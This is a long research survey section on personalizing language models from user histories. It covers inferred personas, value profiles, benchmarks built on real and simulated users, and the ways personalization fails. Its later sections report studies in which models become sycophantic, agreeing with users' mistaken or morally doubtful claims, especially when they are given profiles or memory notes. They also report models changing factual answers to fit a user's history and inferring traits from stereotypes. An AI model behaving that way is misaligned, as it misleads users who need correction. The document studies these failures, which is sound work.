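A language model reads a prompt and two answers, guesses which one the user preferred and explains why. The method discards the explanation if the guess is wrong. It repeats this on ten random subsets of the user's choices and keeps the set of explanations that best predicts other choices by the same user. The language model turns these explanations into a persona. The method then looks for past choices that improve predictions when shown with the persona. The persona and these examples form a prompt that an LLM judge reads before predicting the user's next choice.

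This is a stricter test than the one Balepur and colleagues used for personas inferred from a single pair, because an explanation has to predict choices it wasn't written to explain. But with so few choices, a wrong explanation can pass by luck. If the method held back three choices, a set of explanations no better than guessing would get all three right one time in eight. If ten such sets were independent, the best of them would get all three right about 74% of the time.

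Ryan and colleagues tested the method on real users of PRISM and Chatbot Arena (later LM Arena). The table shows the accuracy of a judge based on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3.

| Judge's information about the user | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 54.4% |
| Persona | 53.7% | 53.8% |
| Selected past choices | 62.0% | 57.8% |
| Persona and selected past choices | 62.0% | 57.0% |

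The examples account for all of the improvement here. Across three model sizes and both datasets, the persona alone beat the uninformed judge in only two of six cases. With better instructions for writing personas, the two smaller models beat the uninformed judge in all four cases using a persona alone, though some of the gains were tiny. On Chatbot Arena, accuracy rose by about 0.8 points with each additional choice the user supplied, up to the 15 tested.

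### Learning from more than a million examples

*From 1,000,000 Users to Every User* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2026) addresses the shortage of data for each user by training on data from a very large population. Its dataset, AlignX, contains over 1.3 million personalized preference examples. The information about a user can include demographic details, posts and labeled pairs.

Li and colleagues use this data in two ways. In-context alignment trains a model to answer with the user's information in its prompt. Preference-bridged alignment adds a step before answering, in which the model estimates the user's preferences along psychological and behavioral dimensions. They report an average accuracy gain of 17.06% over existing methods on four benchmarks, and say that the models adapt to preferences that weren't in the training data.

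In POPI's tests on AlignX, the benefit of personalization depended heavily on the kind of user information available. Chen, Liu and colleagues trained a generator on unsummarized user information. On a measure where the unpersonalized model scores 50%, this generator reached 92.5% with demographic descriptions, but only 57.4% with the user's posts and 56.0% with labeled pairs. In PRISM, demographic details reveal little about what people prefer, so AlignX's descriptions are probably much more closely tied to its preference labels than real demographics would be. The results for posts and pairs are a better guide to how hard it is to infer preferences from someone's history.

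### Profiles of values

Most of the summaries so far describe how an answer should be written, such as whether it should be brief, detailed or balanced. A value profile describes which of a user's goals should matter most when they conflict. If someone asks whether to leave a secure job to start a business, a value profile may change the model's recommendation rather than just the length of its advice.

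In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) build profiles from a 57-item questionnaire rather than from a user's history. The questionnaire measures 19 values from the work of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, including security, achievement and concern for others. The researchers subtract each person's average rating from that person's scores, so the profile shows which values the person ranks above others.

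For each question, a language model rates every value's relevance, $r_v$, as 0, 0.5 or 1. Multiplying this by the user's score, $u_v$, gives

$$s_v = u_v \cdot r_v$$

Suppose a user scores 0.8 for self-direction, 1.0 for achievement and −0.5 for security. If the relevance of these values to the job question is 1, 0.5 and 1, multiplying each score by its relevance gives 0.8, 0.5 and −0.5. The prompt then includes an instruction to emphasize self-direction and achievement and give security less weight.

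The researchers tested this on dilemmas written by a language model, using 152 profiles from a survey of 959 Americans. The table shows how closely the ranking of values expressed in an answer matched the ranking in the user's profile, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. It also shows a language model's rating of the answer's reasoning, from 1 to 5.

| Information about the user | Match with values | Reasoning |
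|---|---|---|
| None | 0.131 | 4.00 |
| Demographics | 0.133 | 3.95 |
| All 19 values | 0.292 | 3.64 |
| Values relevant to the question | 0.372 | 3.81 |
| Relevant values, with extra training for each value | 0.522 | 3.41 |

Choosing the relevant values worked better than giving the model the whole profile. Adapting POPI's summary to each prompt helped much less, raising its average win rate on ELIX only from 70.8% to 72.1%. This may be because the summaries on ELIX were only about 50 tokens long and so contained little irrelevant material.

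Language models also rated which values the answers expressed, and human readers saw a smaller effect than the models did. On a six-point scale, the readers rated the presence of the targeted values at 4.44 in ordinary answers and 4.62 in answers written with those values in the prompt. The study measures whether an answer reflects a user's values, but not whether the user would prefer it. Someone who values achievement might still want advice that challenges that value. The method also worked less well for users who put power or achievement first, perhaps because the model's earlier training favored caution and concern for others.

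### Does the model need a written profile?

A summary of a user's history, like a persona inferred from a label, adds no new information about the user, so a model that used the history perfectly wouldn't need it. In practice, a summary can help by removing irrelevant detail and stating a pattern the model might otherwise miss.

The table compares the two on how often a model favored the answer the user had chosen. The tests differ too much to compare results across rows.

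| Test | Written profile | Past choices |
|---|---|---|
| PLUS, two simulated types | 69.4% | 59.6% |
| PLUS, new subject | 93.7% | 72.5% |
| POPI on ELIX, generator trained | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| POPI on AlignX, generator trained | 52.5% | 56.0% |
| SynthesizeMe on Chatbot Arena, 70-billion-parameter judge | 53.7% | 62.0% |

Using a larger model to read a user's history doesn't necessarily remove the advantage of a summary. In the test with two simulated types, reward models with 7 or 8 billion parameters that read past choices directly reached at most 61.8%, well below PLUS. On AlignX, however, a trained generator did 2 to 3.5 points better with the original information than with POPI's summaries in all four tests.

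Tang, Akyürek and colleagues (2025) studied this question directly in *WikiPersonas*, an earlier version of *Is Active Persona Inference Necessary for Aligning Small Models to Personal Preferences?* They chose 50 famous people with contrasting views on subjects such as diet and politics, and had GPT-4 write 200 questions for each. Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, wrote four answers to each question, and GPT-4 predicted which one the person would prefer. Human annotators agreed with 78% of GPT-4's predictions.

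The researchers then compared several texts that could precede a new question:

- examples of the person's earlier questions and preferred answers
- a profile that Zephyr inferred from these examples
- a profile that GPT-4 inferred from the same examples
- a profile that GPT-4 wrote knowing the person's name

Without further training, the examples and Zephyr's own profile each helped slightly, while the profile based on the name helped most. Neither prompting with examples nor training a separate model for each person was both effective and efficient. The researchers also trained one model on data from many of these people, placing a profile before each question, and tested it on people outside the training data. They conclude that inferred preferences make personalization effective, especially where people's views clash, and serve new people more equally.

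The quality of the profile matters, though, and a small model may not be able to write a good one. Tang and colleagues measured the word overlap between each inferred profile and the one based on the person's name. Zephyr's profiles scored 0.23 against the right person's profile and 0.22 against a random person's, so they contained almost nothing specific to the person. GPT-4's scored 0.29 and 0.26. The results for the name-based profiles may also be too optimistic, because GPT-4 supplied both these profiles and the preference labels, and its mistaken beliefs about a person could appear in both.

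### What users and developers gain from text

Users can correct a written profile directly, unlike the numbers in VPL or PAL. A user who has stopped eating meat could delete the line about eating it, and the next answer could reflect the change. Nam and colleagues suggest letting users edit their summaries but didn't test whether people would notice mistakes or whether their corrections would improve the answers.

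Users may be able to read a profile without understanding its effects. Training a summarizer and a reward model together could turn a phrase into a signal between them, with a meaning no reader would expect. Chen, Liu and colleagues therefore test a summary by whether it transfers to other models. If it works only with the reward model used in training, it probably relies on that model's quirks.

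When a profile transfers between models, a developer can replace the model that answers users without learning everyone's preferences again. The profile can also come from a cheaper model. Ryan and colleagues found that prompts made with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model improved GPT-4o-mini's predictions on PRISM.

### Lost detail, invented traits and changing preferences

Summaries can leave out information a model needs. One PLUS summary describes a PRISM participant as wanting a balance between detail and brevity, which doesn't help much in choosing between a long answer and a short one. Ryan and colleagues suggest that past choices convey subtle preferences that a persona misses, which would explain why their judge needed the examples.

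A profile can also describe traits that the user doesn't have. When PLUS's untrained summarizer read choices that depended only on whether an answer was about cats or dogs, it sometimes described the user as preferring short, factual answers. Training on predictions discourages such mistakes only if they make the predictions worse, so a false trait that happens to fit the user's choices can survive.

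Ryan and colleagues compared SynthesizeMe's personas with what PRISM participants had written about what they wanted from a language model. GPT-4o-mini judged 56.1% of the personas from the largest model to be a strong match for the right participant. It also judged about 47% of random pairings to be a strong match, which means much of each persona could have described someone else.

Even an accurate trait in a profile can lead to awkward answers. When a participant asked about the appeal of owning cats, the model (GPT-4o or GPT-4.1) used the PLUS summary to link cats' autonomy to the participant's own appreciation of independence.

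Most of these methods also assume that preferences stay the same. POPI looks for stable preferences that apply to any prompt, and PLUS's test on PRISM assumes that what someone liked in five conversations will predict their choice in a sixth. *Towards Proactive Personalization through Profile Customization for Individual Users in Dialogues* (2025) argues that a personal assistant should instead keep inferring preferences as a conversation continues and store them in a single memory.

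Such a memory would have to handle conflicts between old and new evidence. If a user has chosen steak recipes fifty times and then mentions becoming vegetarian, the latest remark should outweigh the earlier choices. But if a usually talkative user asks for one short answer while boarding a train, that request shouldn't outweigh their earlier behavior. A profile that just reads "likes steak" or "wants short answers" doesn't show how old the evidence is or how much there was, so a model updating the profile would also need to keep the dates and sources.

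## How well do these methods predict what real users prefer?

Researchers usually test a personalization method on data they chose or built for it, so results from different papers don't show which method works best. *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the field has no generally accepted benchmark. A few papers run several methods on the same data, and their results depend heavily on whether the users are real.

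### Three kinds of test user

Some tests use recorded choices from real people. They need several choices linked to the same person, which *EpiPersona* (2026) describes as exceedingly difficult to collect. It names PRISM and Chatbot Arena as two of the few public datasets that have them. A method that does well on this data can predict which answers people chose for their own prompts. But those people were choosing between answers other models had already given, so the result doesn't show that they would like an answer written specially for them.

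Other tests use a language model in place of the user. In *Drift* (2025), GPT-4-turbo scores answers for ten invented personas, and its scores determine which answer counts as preferred by each persona. According to the paper, evaluation has to apply exactly the same criteria as the training labels, which is hard to arrange with human judges. The test is therefore consistent, but it measures whether a method can learn how GPT-4-turbo scores answers for each persona. If GPT-4-turbo always gives longer answers higher scores for practical personas, a method gets credit for learning that pattern even if real practical people don't prefer them.

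A third approach simulates users with existing reward models. PersonalLLM, a widely used dataset, gives each simulated user a different set of weights on several reward models. Suppose one reward model gives 3 to the brownie answer with packaging advice and 1 to the direct answer, while another gives them 0 and 2. For a user with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the packaging answer scores 2.1 and the direct answer 1.3. For a user with the weights reversed, the scores are 0.9 and 1.7, so this user prefers the direct answer.

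Success on these users shows that a method can recover hidden weights from choices. But many personalization methods assume that preferences are a weighted sum of shared features, and these users' preferences were constructed that way. The simulated users in the VPL experiments are simpler, since each puts all the weight on one quality, such as honesty. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (September 2026) still evaluates its method only on PersonalLLM and two versions of the VPL data.

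### The same methods on different users

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on three datasets. P-Soups uses invented personas with opposing tastes in expertise, detail and style. PersonalLLM uses reward models to simulate users. The third dataset contains real annotators' choices between summaries of Reddit posts.

| Dataset | Users | Pairs with any disagreement | How often a user agrees with the majority |
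|---|---|---|---|
| P-Soups | 6 personas | 100% | 51–59% |
| PersonalLLM | 8 reward models | 87% | 33–93% |
| Reddit summaries | 5 annotators | 49% | 81–87% |

Personalization helped most on P-Soups. According to the abstract, methods could differ by 36% when users strongly disagreed. On the Reddit summaries, nearly every method did about as well as an ordinary reward model. The exception was a method that gave a 7-billion-parameter language model three of the user's past choices and asked it to predict the next one. This method performed close to chance on all three datasets.

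The last column of the table explains most of this. A single model that always picked the majority's choice would be right 81% to 87% of the time for each Reddit annotator, but only slightly more often than chance for a P-Soups persona. P-Soups guarantees that there are differences in preference for personalization to learn. The Reddit result comes from only five people, whom the researchers chose because they had labeled the most summaries.

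An average can also hide a large benefit for a few users. One PersonalLLM user agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. The ordinary reward model predicted this user's preferences poorly, but a separate model trained on the user's own labels captured them. On the two simulated datasets, however, training separate reward models reduced their accuracy on safety and reasoning tests by up to 20%.

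For new users, the best method was group preference optimization (GPO), which trains a small network to predict choices from a few examples. With 30 to 300 labels from a new PersonalLLM user, GPO performed nearly as well as a model trained on that user's full data. Few real users in public datasets have provided that many labels.

### Predicting recorded choices

PersonalRewardBench, which Ryan and colleagues introduced along with SynthesizeMe, is the main benchmark built from real users' choices. They started with Chatbot Arena and PRISM and kept only people with at least five preference pairs. They then used GPT-4o-mini to select prompts where personalization seemed useful, and kept the pairs on which five LLM judges disagreed most. This left 131 of 13,383 Arena users, with a median of seven pairs each, and 723 PRISM participants, with a median of 22.

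The table shows how often methods based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model predicted the choices of users in the test set.

| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 68.3% | 64.3% |
| Same, with SynthesizeMe persona | 67.3% | 63.1% |
| Same, with persona and selected past choices | 69.7% | 62.7% |
| LLM judge with persona and selected past choices | 61.6% | 55.2% |
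| GPO | 56.7% | 56.5% |
| VPL | 54.9% | 58.2% |
| PAL | 56.7% | 54.2% |

The ordinary reward model beat GPO, VPL and PAL by 6 to 13 points without any information about the user. But it had more training data, because it doesn't need several labels from each person and could use the unfiltered datasets. The table therefore shows that thousands of other people's labels were more useful than a few of the user's own, not that personalization makes predictions worse.

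The first three rows are a fairer test of what user information adds because they start from the same kind of reward model. Their accuracies differ by less than the margin of error, about 5 points for Arena and 2 for PRISM. With a 70-billion-parameter model, adding a persona raised accuracy from 71.5% to 72.2% on Arena and from 63.5% to 64.0% on PRISM, but both gains are also within the margin of error.

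The way Ryan and colleagues selected pairs makes these results harder to interpret. Judges may disagree about a pair because the choice depends on personal taste, or because the two answers are about equally good. In the second case, the user's choice may be too close to random for any method to predict. The selection also disadvantages LLM judges by keeping the pairs that are hardest for them.

Later work on real users had similar results. Eldagla and colleagues found no reliable benefit from personal scores on PRISM or Community Alignment. To check whether their method was suppressing personal differences, they removed the penalty that keeps those differences small, but accuracy on Community Alignment still didn't improve.

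*PerSPL* (October 2026) reports a more positive result, with higher average accuracy than seven other methods on four benchmarks, which include data from real users of Reddit and Chatbot Arena. But its method also trains on single answers that nobody has compared with others. Extra training data can improve the scores that all users share, so the method's lead doesn't show how much of the gain comes from personalization.

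The ranking of methods also changes with the task. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) used Amazon, Yelp and Google reviews to test how well each method picked the best of 64 candidate texts for a user, measured by word overlap with a reference text. SynthesizeMe's judge achieved only 1% to 2% of the improvement possible with perfect selection, and a judge without the persona did no worse. VPL, which trailed the ordinary reward model on PersonalRewardBench, was the strongest of the methods that split rewards into shared and personal parts.

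### Letting users judge the answers

Predicting old choices is only useful if it leads to answers that people like better. The most direct evidence comes from PRISM-X, in which Kirk and colleagues had returning PRISM participants talk to four models:

- a standard Llama model with 8 billion parameters
- the same model after DPO on all participants' PRISM labels
- a version trained with P-DPO, with separate settings for each participant
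- a Llama model with a description of the participant in its prompt

Participants preferred both models trained on PRISM to the other two. But the personalized model was only marginally better than the one trained on everyone's pooled labels, so most of the benefit came from preferences that participants shared.

Pooled training can also adapt to users indirectly. People who want different things often ask different questions, so a model can learn which style suits a kind of prompt without knowing who wrote it. Kirk and colleagues suggest that this may explain part of the pooled model's success. The personalized model also had limited data, since PRISM contains an average of about 46 ratings per person and these were two years old. More or newer data might have increased its lead.

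Kirk and colleagues then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. The simulated participants ranked the four models in roughly the same order as the real ones. But GPT-4o predicted a person's judgments far less well than that person's other judgments did. The simulated participants also raised different topics, resembled one another more than real people do, and were more easily swayed by an answer's position on the screen.

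A simulator can get the overall ranking right without any information about individuals. If nearly everyone prefers one model to another, a simulator that gives every participant the same average tastes will rank the two models correctly. Developers may therefore be able to use simulated users to find out which of two models is more popular, but not whether a model has adapted to the right person.

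### Real histories with written criteria

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to PersonalRewardBench, combines real users' histories with answers written for the test. It has 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle and society, each from a different user. Each question comes with the user's earlier questions and about five points that the user wanted an answer to cover. For example, someone with a problem at work might want advice on talking to their supervisor.

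Gemini 3 Flash wrote two answers to each question, one that covers these points and one that avoids them. A reward model is correct if it scores the first answer higher. The users never saw either answer, so the test measures whether a model's scores match their stated needs rather than predict their choices.

Gemini 3 Flash had the best result, 75.9% on lifestyle questions, without seeing the user's history. Ma and colleagues left the history out of their main comparison because ordinary reward models aren't trained to use it, and adding it directly made them less accurate. They attribute the high score to overlap between what a particular user wants and what most people would want. For instance, talking to a supervisor is sensible advice for almost anyone with a problem at work.

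General quality and style may also have helped. Five annotators rated the answers that covered the user's points as more helpful (4.97 versus 4.30 out of 5 on the society questions). Simple classifiers that used only style, such as sentence length or the frequency of words like "the" and "of", identified the right answer 61% to 65% of the time. Ma and colleagues argue that reward models don't rely on style, since rewording all the answers changed accuracy by at most 2.1 percentage points.

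When Gemini 3 Flash was also given the user's criteria, it was right 98% to 99% of the time. The main difficulty is therefore working out the criteria from the history, since applying them is easy. A model trained to predict the criteria from the history made up for the accuracy lost by adding the history directly, and often did better than using no history. Among the methods built on an 8-billion-parameter model, the best result with a history was VPL's 70.5% on lifestyle questions, 3 percentage points higher than without one.

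Ma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model's score on the benchmark predicts the quality of the answers it helps produce. They used each of six reward models to pick the best of 16 answers from a small language model and, separately, to train that model. An LLM judge then checked the resulting answers against each user's points. The rank correlation between the benchmark scores and the judge's results was 0.26 for picking answers and 0.37 for training, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. For PersonalRewardBench scores, the correlation was at most 0.14.

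The paper's claim that its benchmark faithfully predicts practical performance is too strong. With only six models, a correlation must be almost 0.9 to be statistically significant. The reward model with the lowest benchmark score, a 1.8-billion-parameter version of InternLM2, came second in both practical tests.

### Matching preferences by personality

A user's history may contain nothing about the subject of a new question. *PACIFIC* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether personality can make up for the missing information, using the Big Five traits from psychology: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. For example, if someone's preferences in other areas suggest they are extraverted, a model might recommend festival tickets close to the stage instead of a quiet seat at the back.

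The users in this test are invented. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 1,200 preferences, each designed to express a high or low level of one trait, along with a question and four possible answers. It also rated the trait that each preference and answer expressed. GPT-4o-mini filtered the results, and 15 people checked a sample.

A model then had to choose the right answer after reading five preferences about other subjects. The table shows the results for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model.

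| Preferences given to the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 25.75% |
| A mixture of traits | 29.25% |
| Found by ordinary text search | 30.25% |
| Found by a search tool trained to match traits | 43% |
| Same trait as the question | 63% |
| Same trait as the question, with the trait labeled | 76% |

The increase from 29.25% to 76% comes from using the dataset's own labels to select the matching preferences and then showing those labels to the model, not from inferring anyone's personality. A real system wouldn't have these labels. The fairest estimate of what the method achieves without them is the rise from 30.25% to 43% with the trained search tool.

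When Zhao and colleagues asked Gemma to name the trait behind a preference, it was right 54.5% of the time. It identified every high level of a trait but at most 40% of the low levels. The researchers suspect that preference tuning has made models less likely to describe users in ways that sound unflattering, such as calling them closed to new experiences.

Even the 43% applies to a setting where preferences follow personality by design, because the right answer has to express the same trait as the preference. The only evidence from people is that annotators preferred the intended answer 91% of the time when a question matched their strongest trait. This doesn't show that personality explains the choice, because there was no comparison group of people who lacked the trait, and many of them might have preferred the same answer.

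### What an LLM judge can't see

Many results for personas and profiles depend on an LLM judge. The judge usually reads the same description of the user that the model used to write its answer and knows nothing else about them, so it can check whether the answer fits the description but not whether the description is accurate. If a profile wrongly states that the teacher with the brownies wants short answers, the judge will reward a model for leaving out the packaging advice she needs. It may also reward an answer just for mentioning the description, which would fit the inflated scores that Zhang and colleagues found.

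Giving a judge information about real people hardly helps it predict their choices. On the PRISM part of PersonalRewardBench, demographic details left the accuracy of a judge based on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model almost unchanged, at 53.9%. The most accurate judge that Ryan and colleagues tested on PRISM was GPT-4o-mini with SynthesizeMe's prompts, at 58.9%. These preference pairs are unusually hard for judges, but a judge that predicts a person's choices poorly is also a poor guide to whether that person would like a new answer.

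Judges do much better when the criteria are explicit. In Personalized RewardBench, an LLM judge and human annotators favored the same answer in 97.5% of pairs. Both had the list of points the user wanted covered, and one answer in each pair was designed to avoid them. The agreement shows that a judge can check answers against a list, but it is weak evidence of how well a judge does when the user's wishes are uncertain. The judge in the persona-tailoring experiments matched people's judgments much less often.

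The PLUS tests did not include a control in which the model receives another user's profile, and adding one would make these evaluations more informative too. The control would be especially informative if the original user compared the answers without knowing which profile produced them. When Eldagla and colleagues swapped users' scores in a similar way, accuracy fell by about 40 points for invented users but hardly changed for real ones.

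### How accurate could any method be?

People don't always make the same choice twice, so even a perfect model of someone's tastes would sometimes predict the wrong choice. Dong and colleagues suggest that people's consistency probably doesn't exceed 90%, while simulated users are often perfectly consistent. They measure the room for personalization as the gap between an ordinary reward model's accuracy and the user's consistency.

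Repeated choices give a rough idea of the limit. If someone picks their usual favorite with probability $p$, no method can predict their choice correctly more often than $p$. The chance that they choose the same answer twice is

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

In the small three-day retest described earlier, people repeated their choice 68% of the time. If they were equally unsure about every pair, $p$ would be 0.8 and the best possible accuracy would be 80%. If they were instead certain about 36% of the pairs and picked at random in the other 64%, they would still repeat 68% of their choices, but the best possible accuracy would be 68%. The limit is therefore between 68% and 80%.

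The ordinary reward model in PersonalRewardBench predicted 64% of PRISM choices. If PRISM participants were as inconsistent as the people in the retest, knowing each person's tastes perfectly would add only 4 to 16 points. With perfectly consistent simulated users, a model that started at 64% could gain 36 points. This is one reason results on simulated users can look so much better.

The retest involved only ten people and different questions, so the limit for PRISM could be higher. Ryan and colleagues also removed PRISM pairs whose ratings were less than 10 points apart, which should have made the remaining choices more consistent. Dong and colleagues couldn't measure consistency for the Reddit annotators either, because the data contain no repeated judgments.

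## When should a model not adapt to what it infers about a user?

A model can infer a user's persona correctly and still give a worse answer by adapting to it. Balepur and colleagues report that their persona-tailored model treats every persona as harmless. If a persona is malicious, irrelevant to the question or tied to a sensitive trait, the model may write something inaccurate, biased or off-topic to fit it. They trained it only on personas that suited its target answers, so it had no examples of when to ignore one.

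They propose three safeguards for future work:

- Train the model on unwanted personas, so that it learns when to decline.
- Add a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) that lets the model ignore harmful requests.
- Flag potentially harmful personas before the model uses them.

The third safeguard could miss personas that are harmful only when paired with certain questions. "Prefers natural remedies" is harmless when someone asks about tea, but could be dangerous when they ask how to treat pneumonia. A filter would have to check the persona and the question together.

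### Agreeing with users' mistakes

Researchers call a model sycophantic when it agrees with or flatters a user who needs correcting. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested whether information about a user makes a model more sycophantic. For two weeks, 38 students at U.S. colleges used the study's chatbot for their everyday questions. Five models then gave advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from posts on a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't even hint that the user had done anything wrong.

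The table shows how often this happened without user information and the estimated change in percentage points when the model also received a student's conversations or a memory profile summarizing them.

| Model | No user information | Conversations | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
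| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

The profiles came with an instruction to personalize the answer, and that instruction may account for much of their effect. Unrelated conversations also made Llama 4 Scout and Gemini more agreeable, by 15 and 9 points, so some of the change has nothing to do with the user.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separates these effects better in a larger experiment. The researchers wrote 3,298 messages for invented users, each designed to get the model to agree with a doubtful claim. They labeled every claim in advance so that models wouldn't lose points for reasonable agreement. Across 14 models, placing the user's profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points, from roughly 22%. A different user's profile made little difference, so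 the increase depended on the profile matching the user.

All 14 models became more sycophantic when given a user profile, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The increase was smaller when a long conversation separated the profile from the message. Even without a profile, models agreed inappropriately more often with users who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement than with open-minded ones (34% compared with 14%).

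Memory systems, which store short notes from past conversations, can have a much larger effect. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, simulated conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken belief, then asked a model a related multiple-choice question. They measured how often the model switched to the user's wrong answer on questions it had answered correctly without context. The table shows the results for GPT-5.2.

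| What the model received | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |

On the moral questions, Mem0 added an average of only 47 tokens to the prompt. Bensal and colleagues attribute the problem to such notes recording the user's belief but often omitting the assistant's correction. Mem0's notes misled the model almost as often when the assistant had pushed back as when it had supported the user. When the user had also admitted the mistake, that rate fell from 42.1% to 6.9% on moral questions. Accurate notes often turned wrong answers into right ones, so the models were following the notes whether or not they were true.

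In most of these comparisons, a short summary had more influence than the conversation behind it. This is a risk for the written profiles described earlier, whose brevity is one of their main advantages. A line such as "believes that lying to a friend is fine" leaves out how confident the user was and what anyone said in reply.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the most alarming figures. It gave 18 models sets of invented memories, and the median model failed 97% of the sycophancy tests. But the researchers searched for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, and they counted a test as failed if any of three answers was sycophantic. A model that gave a sycophantic answer half the time, independently on each attempt, would fail 88% of such tests. The result shows that the weakness is widespread among models, but not how often it affects ordinary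 users.

Preference labels may teach some of this behavior. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that people chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. For invalid claims about morality or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, whereas Community Alignment's annotators slightly favored less agreeable answers. A developer can therefore reduce the problem by changing who supplies the labels and what they judge.

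LLM judges can add to sycophancy. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model to write grading criteria for "supportiveness", the criteria rewarded answers that validated the user's views. They trained a small model on criteria for 20 such values, chosen because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. The model agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% after training on criteria that favored the opposite values.

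### When a user's history changes the facts

A user's history can also distort a model's answers to factual questions. *When Personalization Misleads* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) calls an error a personalization-induced hallucination when the model answers correctly without the user's history and incorrectly with it. To simulate the effect on learning, the paper used small language models as students and larger ones as teachers. The students asked about 100 facts they had previously got wrong. Those whose teachers had access to a user's history gave final answers 10.5% less accurate on average. Real students might notice an odd answer or check it elsewhere, so the drop may be a different size for people.

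Sun and colleagues also developed a correction that works while the model is answering. A classifier uses the model's internal calculations to estimate whether the user's history is distorting a fact. If the estimate passes a threshold, the strictest version of the correction replaces those calculations with the ones the model would have made without the history. Otherwise the history stays, because a question such as "What should I cook tonight?" may depend on it. The researchers report large improvements on a benchmark divided evenly between personal and factual questions.

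Ignoring the user isn't always safer, because advice on cutting calories may suit one reader and endanger another who has an eating disorder. *Safer for Whom?* (2026) describes it as unclear whether disclosing a user's body size changes the safety of answers to otherwise identical requests. Its experiment takes real questions from an eating-disorder support forum and adds short biographies that vary in vulnerability, body mass index, gender and race.

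### Guessing who the user is

Models also infer things about users without being asked to. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) simulated 14,000 conversations about foods, drinks, hobbies and character traits. In most of them, the user mentioned things stereotypically associated with a particular group, such as beer with men. The study tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and used classifiers to detect what each model had inferred about the user from its internal calculations.

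All three models inferred demographic traits from stereotypes, particularly gender and race. In one conversation, a user said he was male and asked about clothing design, and the model came to represent him as a woman. All three models made this kind of mistake about gender. Adjusting their internal calculations toward the user's stated identity largely corrected it.

A wrong impression matters most if it changes the answer. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, tested this with 14.8 million prompts asking for medical, salary or legal advice. They signaled the user's race or gender through a first name, an explicit label or earlier conversations, and also signaled race through African American English. The right answer never depended on either trait. For example, a software engineer in Seattle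 should get the same salary advice whatever their name is.

The results depended on which signal indicated the user's race. Names and earlier conversations made little or no average difference between the answers Black and white users received, while dialect and explicit labels often made a difference. In GPT-5.2's legal advice, some signals led to more favorable answers for Black users and others to less favorable ones. The answers changed in more similar ways for Black and white users identified by the same signal (a correlation of 0.98) than for users of the same race identified by different signals (0.66).

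An audit that uses only names could therefore miss a bias that appears when users write in dialect. The results also weaken the case for personalizing by demographic group, since the models' responses seem to depend on particular words rather than on a consistent estimate of what a group wants.

### What a profile can give away

Ordinary questions can reveal things that a user never meant to share. Jain and colleagues asked two models to guess each student's political views from two weeks of conversations, most of which had nothing to do with politics. GPT-4.1 Mini's description seemed at least somewhat accurate to 71% of the students, and Claude Sonnet 4's to 45%. Students also found a model's explanations of political topics closer to their own views when it had guessed those views correctly.

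A written profile makes such a guess easy to store, share or leak, even if the guess is wrong. A persona inferred from an anonymous label poses less of this risk because it doesn't describe anyone in particular. Numerical descriptions such as VPL's may contain the same information as a written profile, but in a form the user can't inspect. Balepur and colleagues distinguish between users who choose to state a sensitive trait and developers who infer one from past conversations.

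A model can also reveal part of a profile by using it in the wrong place. Suppose the teacher from the earlier examples once asked about her depression, and the model later alludes to it in a letter she is drafting to parents. Pulipaka and colleagues call this cross-domain leakage. The median model failed 53% of their tests for it, though they designed these to be difficult too. GPT-5.2 failed only 4%, so models can avoid most such leaks.

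### Changing the explanation but not the fact

Many of these harms come from confusing two kinds of adaptation. A model can change how it explains a fact to suit the reader, but it shouldn't change what it asserts to match the reader's opinion. Suppose four people ask, "Should I take antibiotics for my cold?"

| What the model knows about the user | A suitable answer |
|---|---|
| Studies nursing | No. Viruses cause colds, and antibiotics attack parts of bacteria that viruses don't have. |
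| Likes short answers | No, antibiotics don't work on colds. |
| Believes antibiotics cured their last cold | No. Colds usually clear up on their own, so you would probably have recovered anyway. |
| Has had a high fever for several days | Antibiotics won't treat a cold, but see a doctor, because you may have something else. |

All four answers state that antibiotics don't treat colds, because a user's belief that they do isn't evidence that they do. The first two differ in detail, and the third addresses the user's reasoning but doesn't accept its conclusion. The fourth gives different advice because the fever is evidence about the user's illness.

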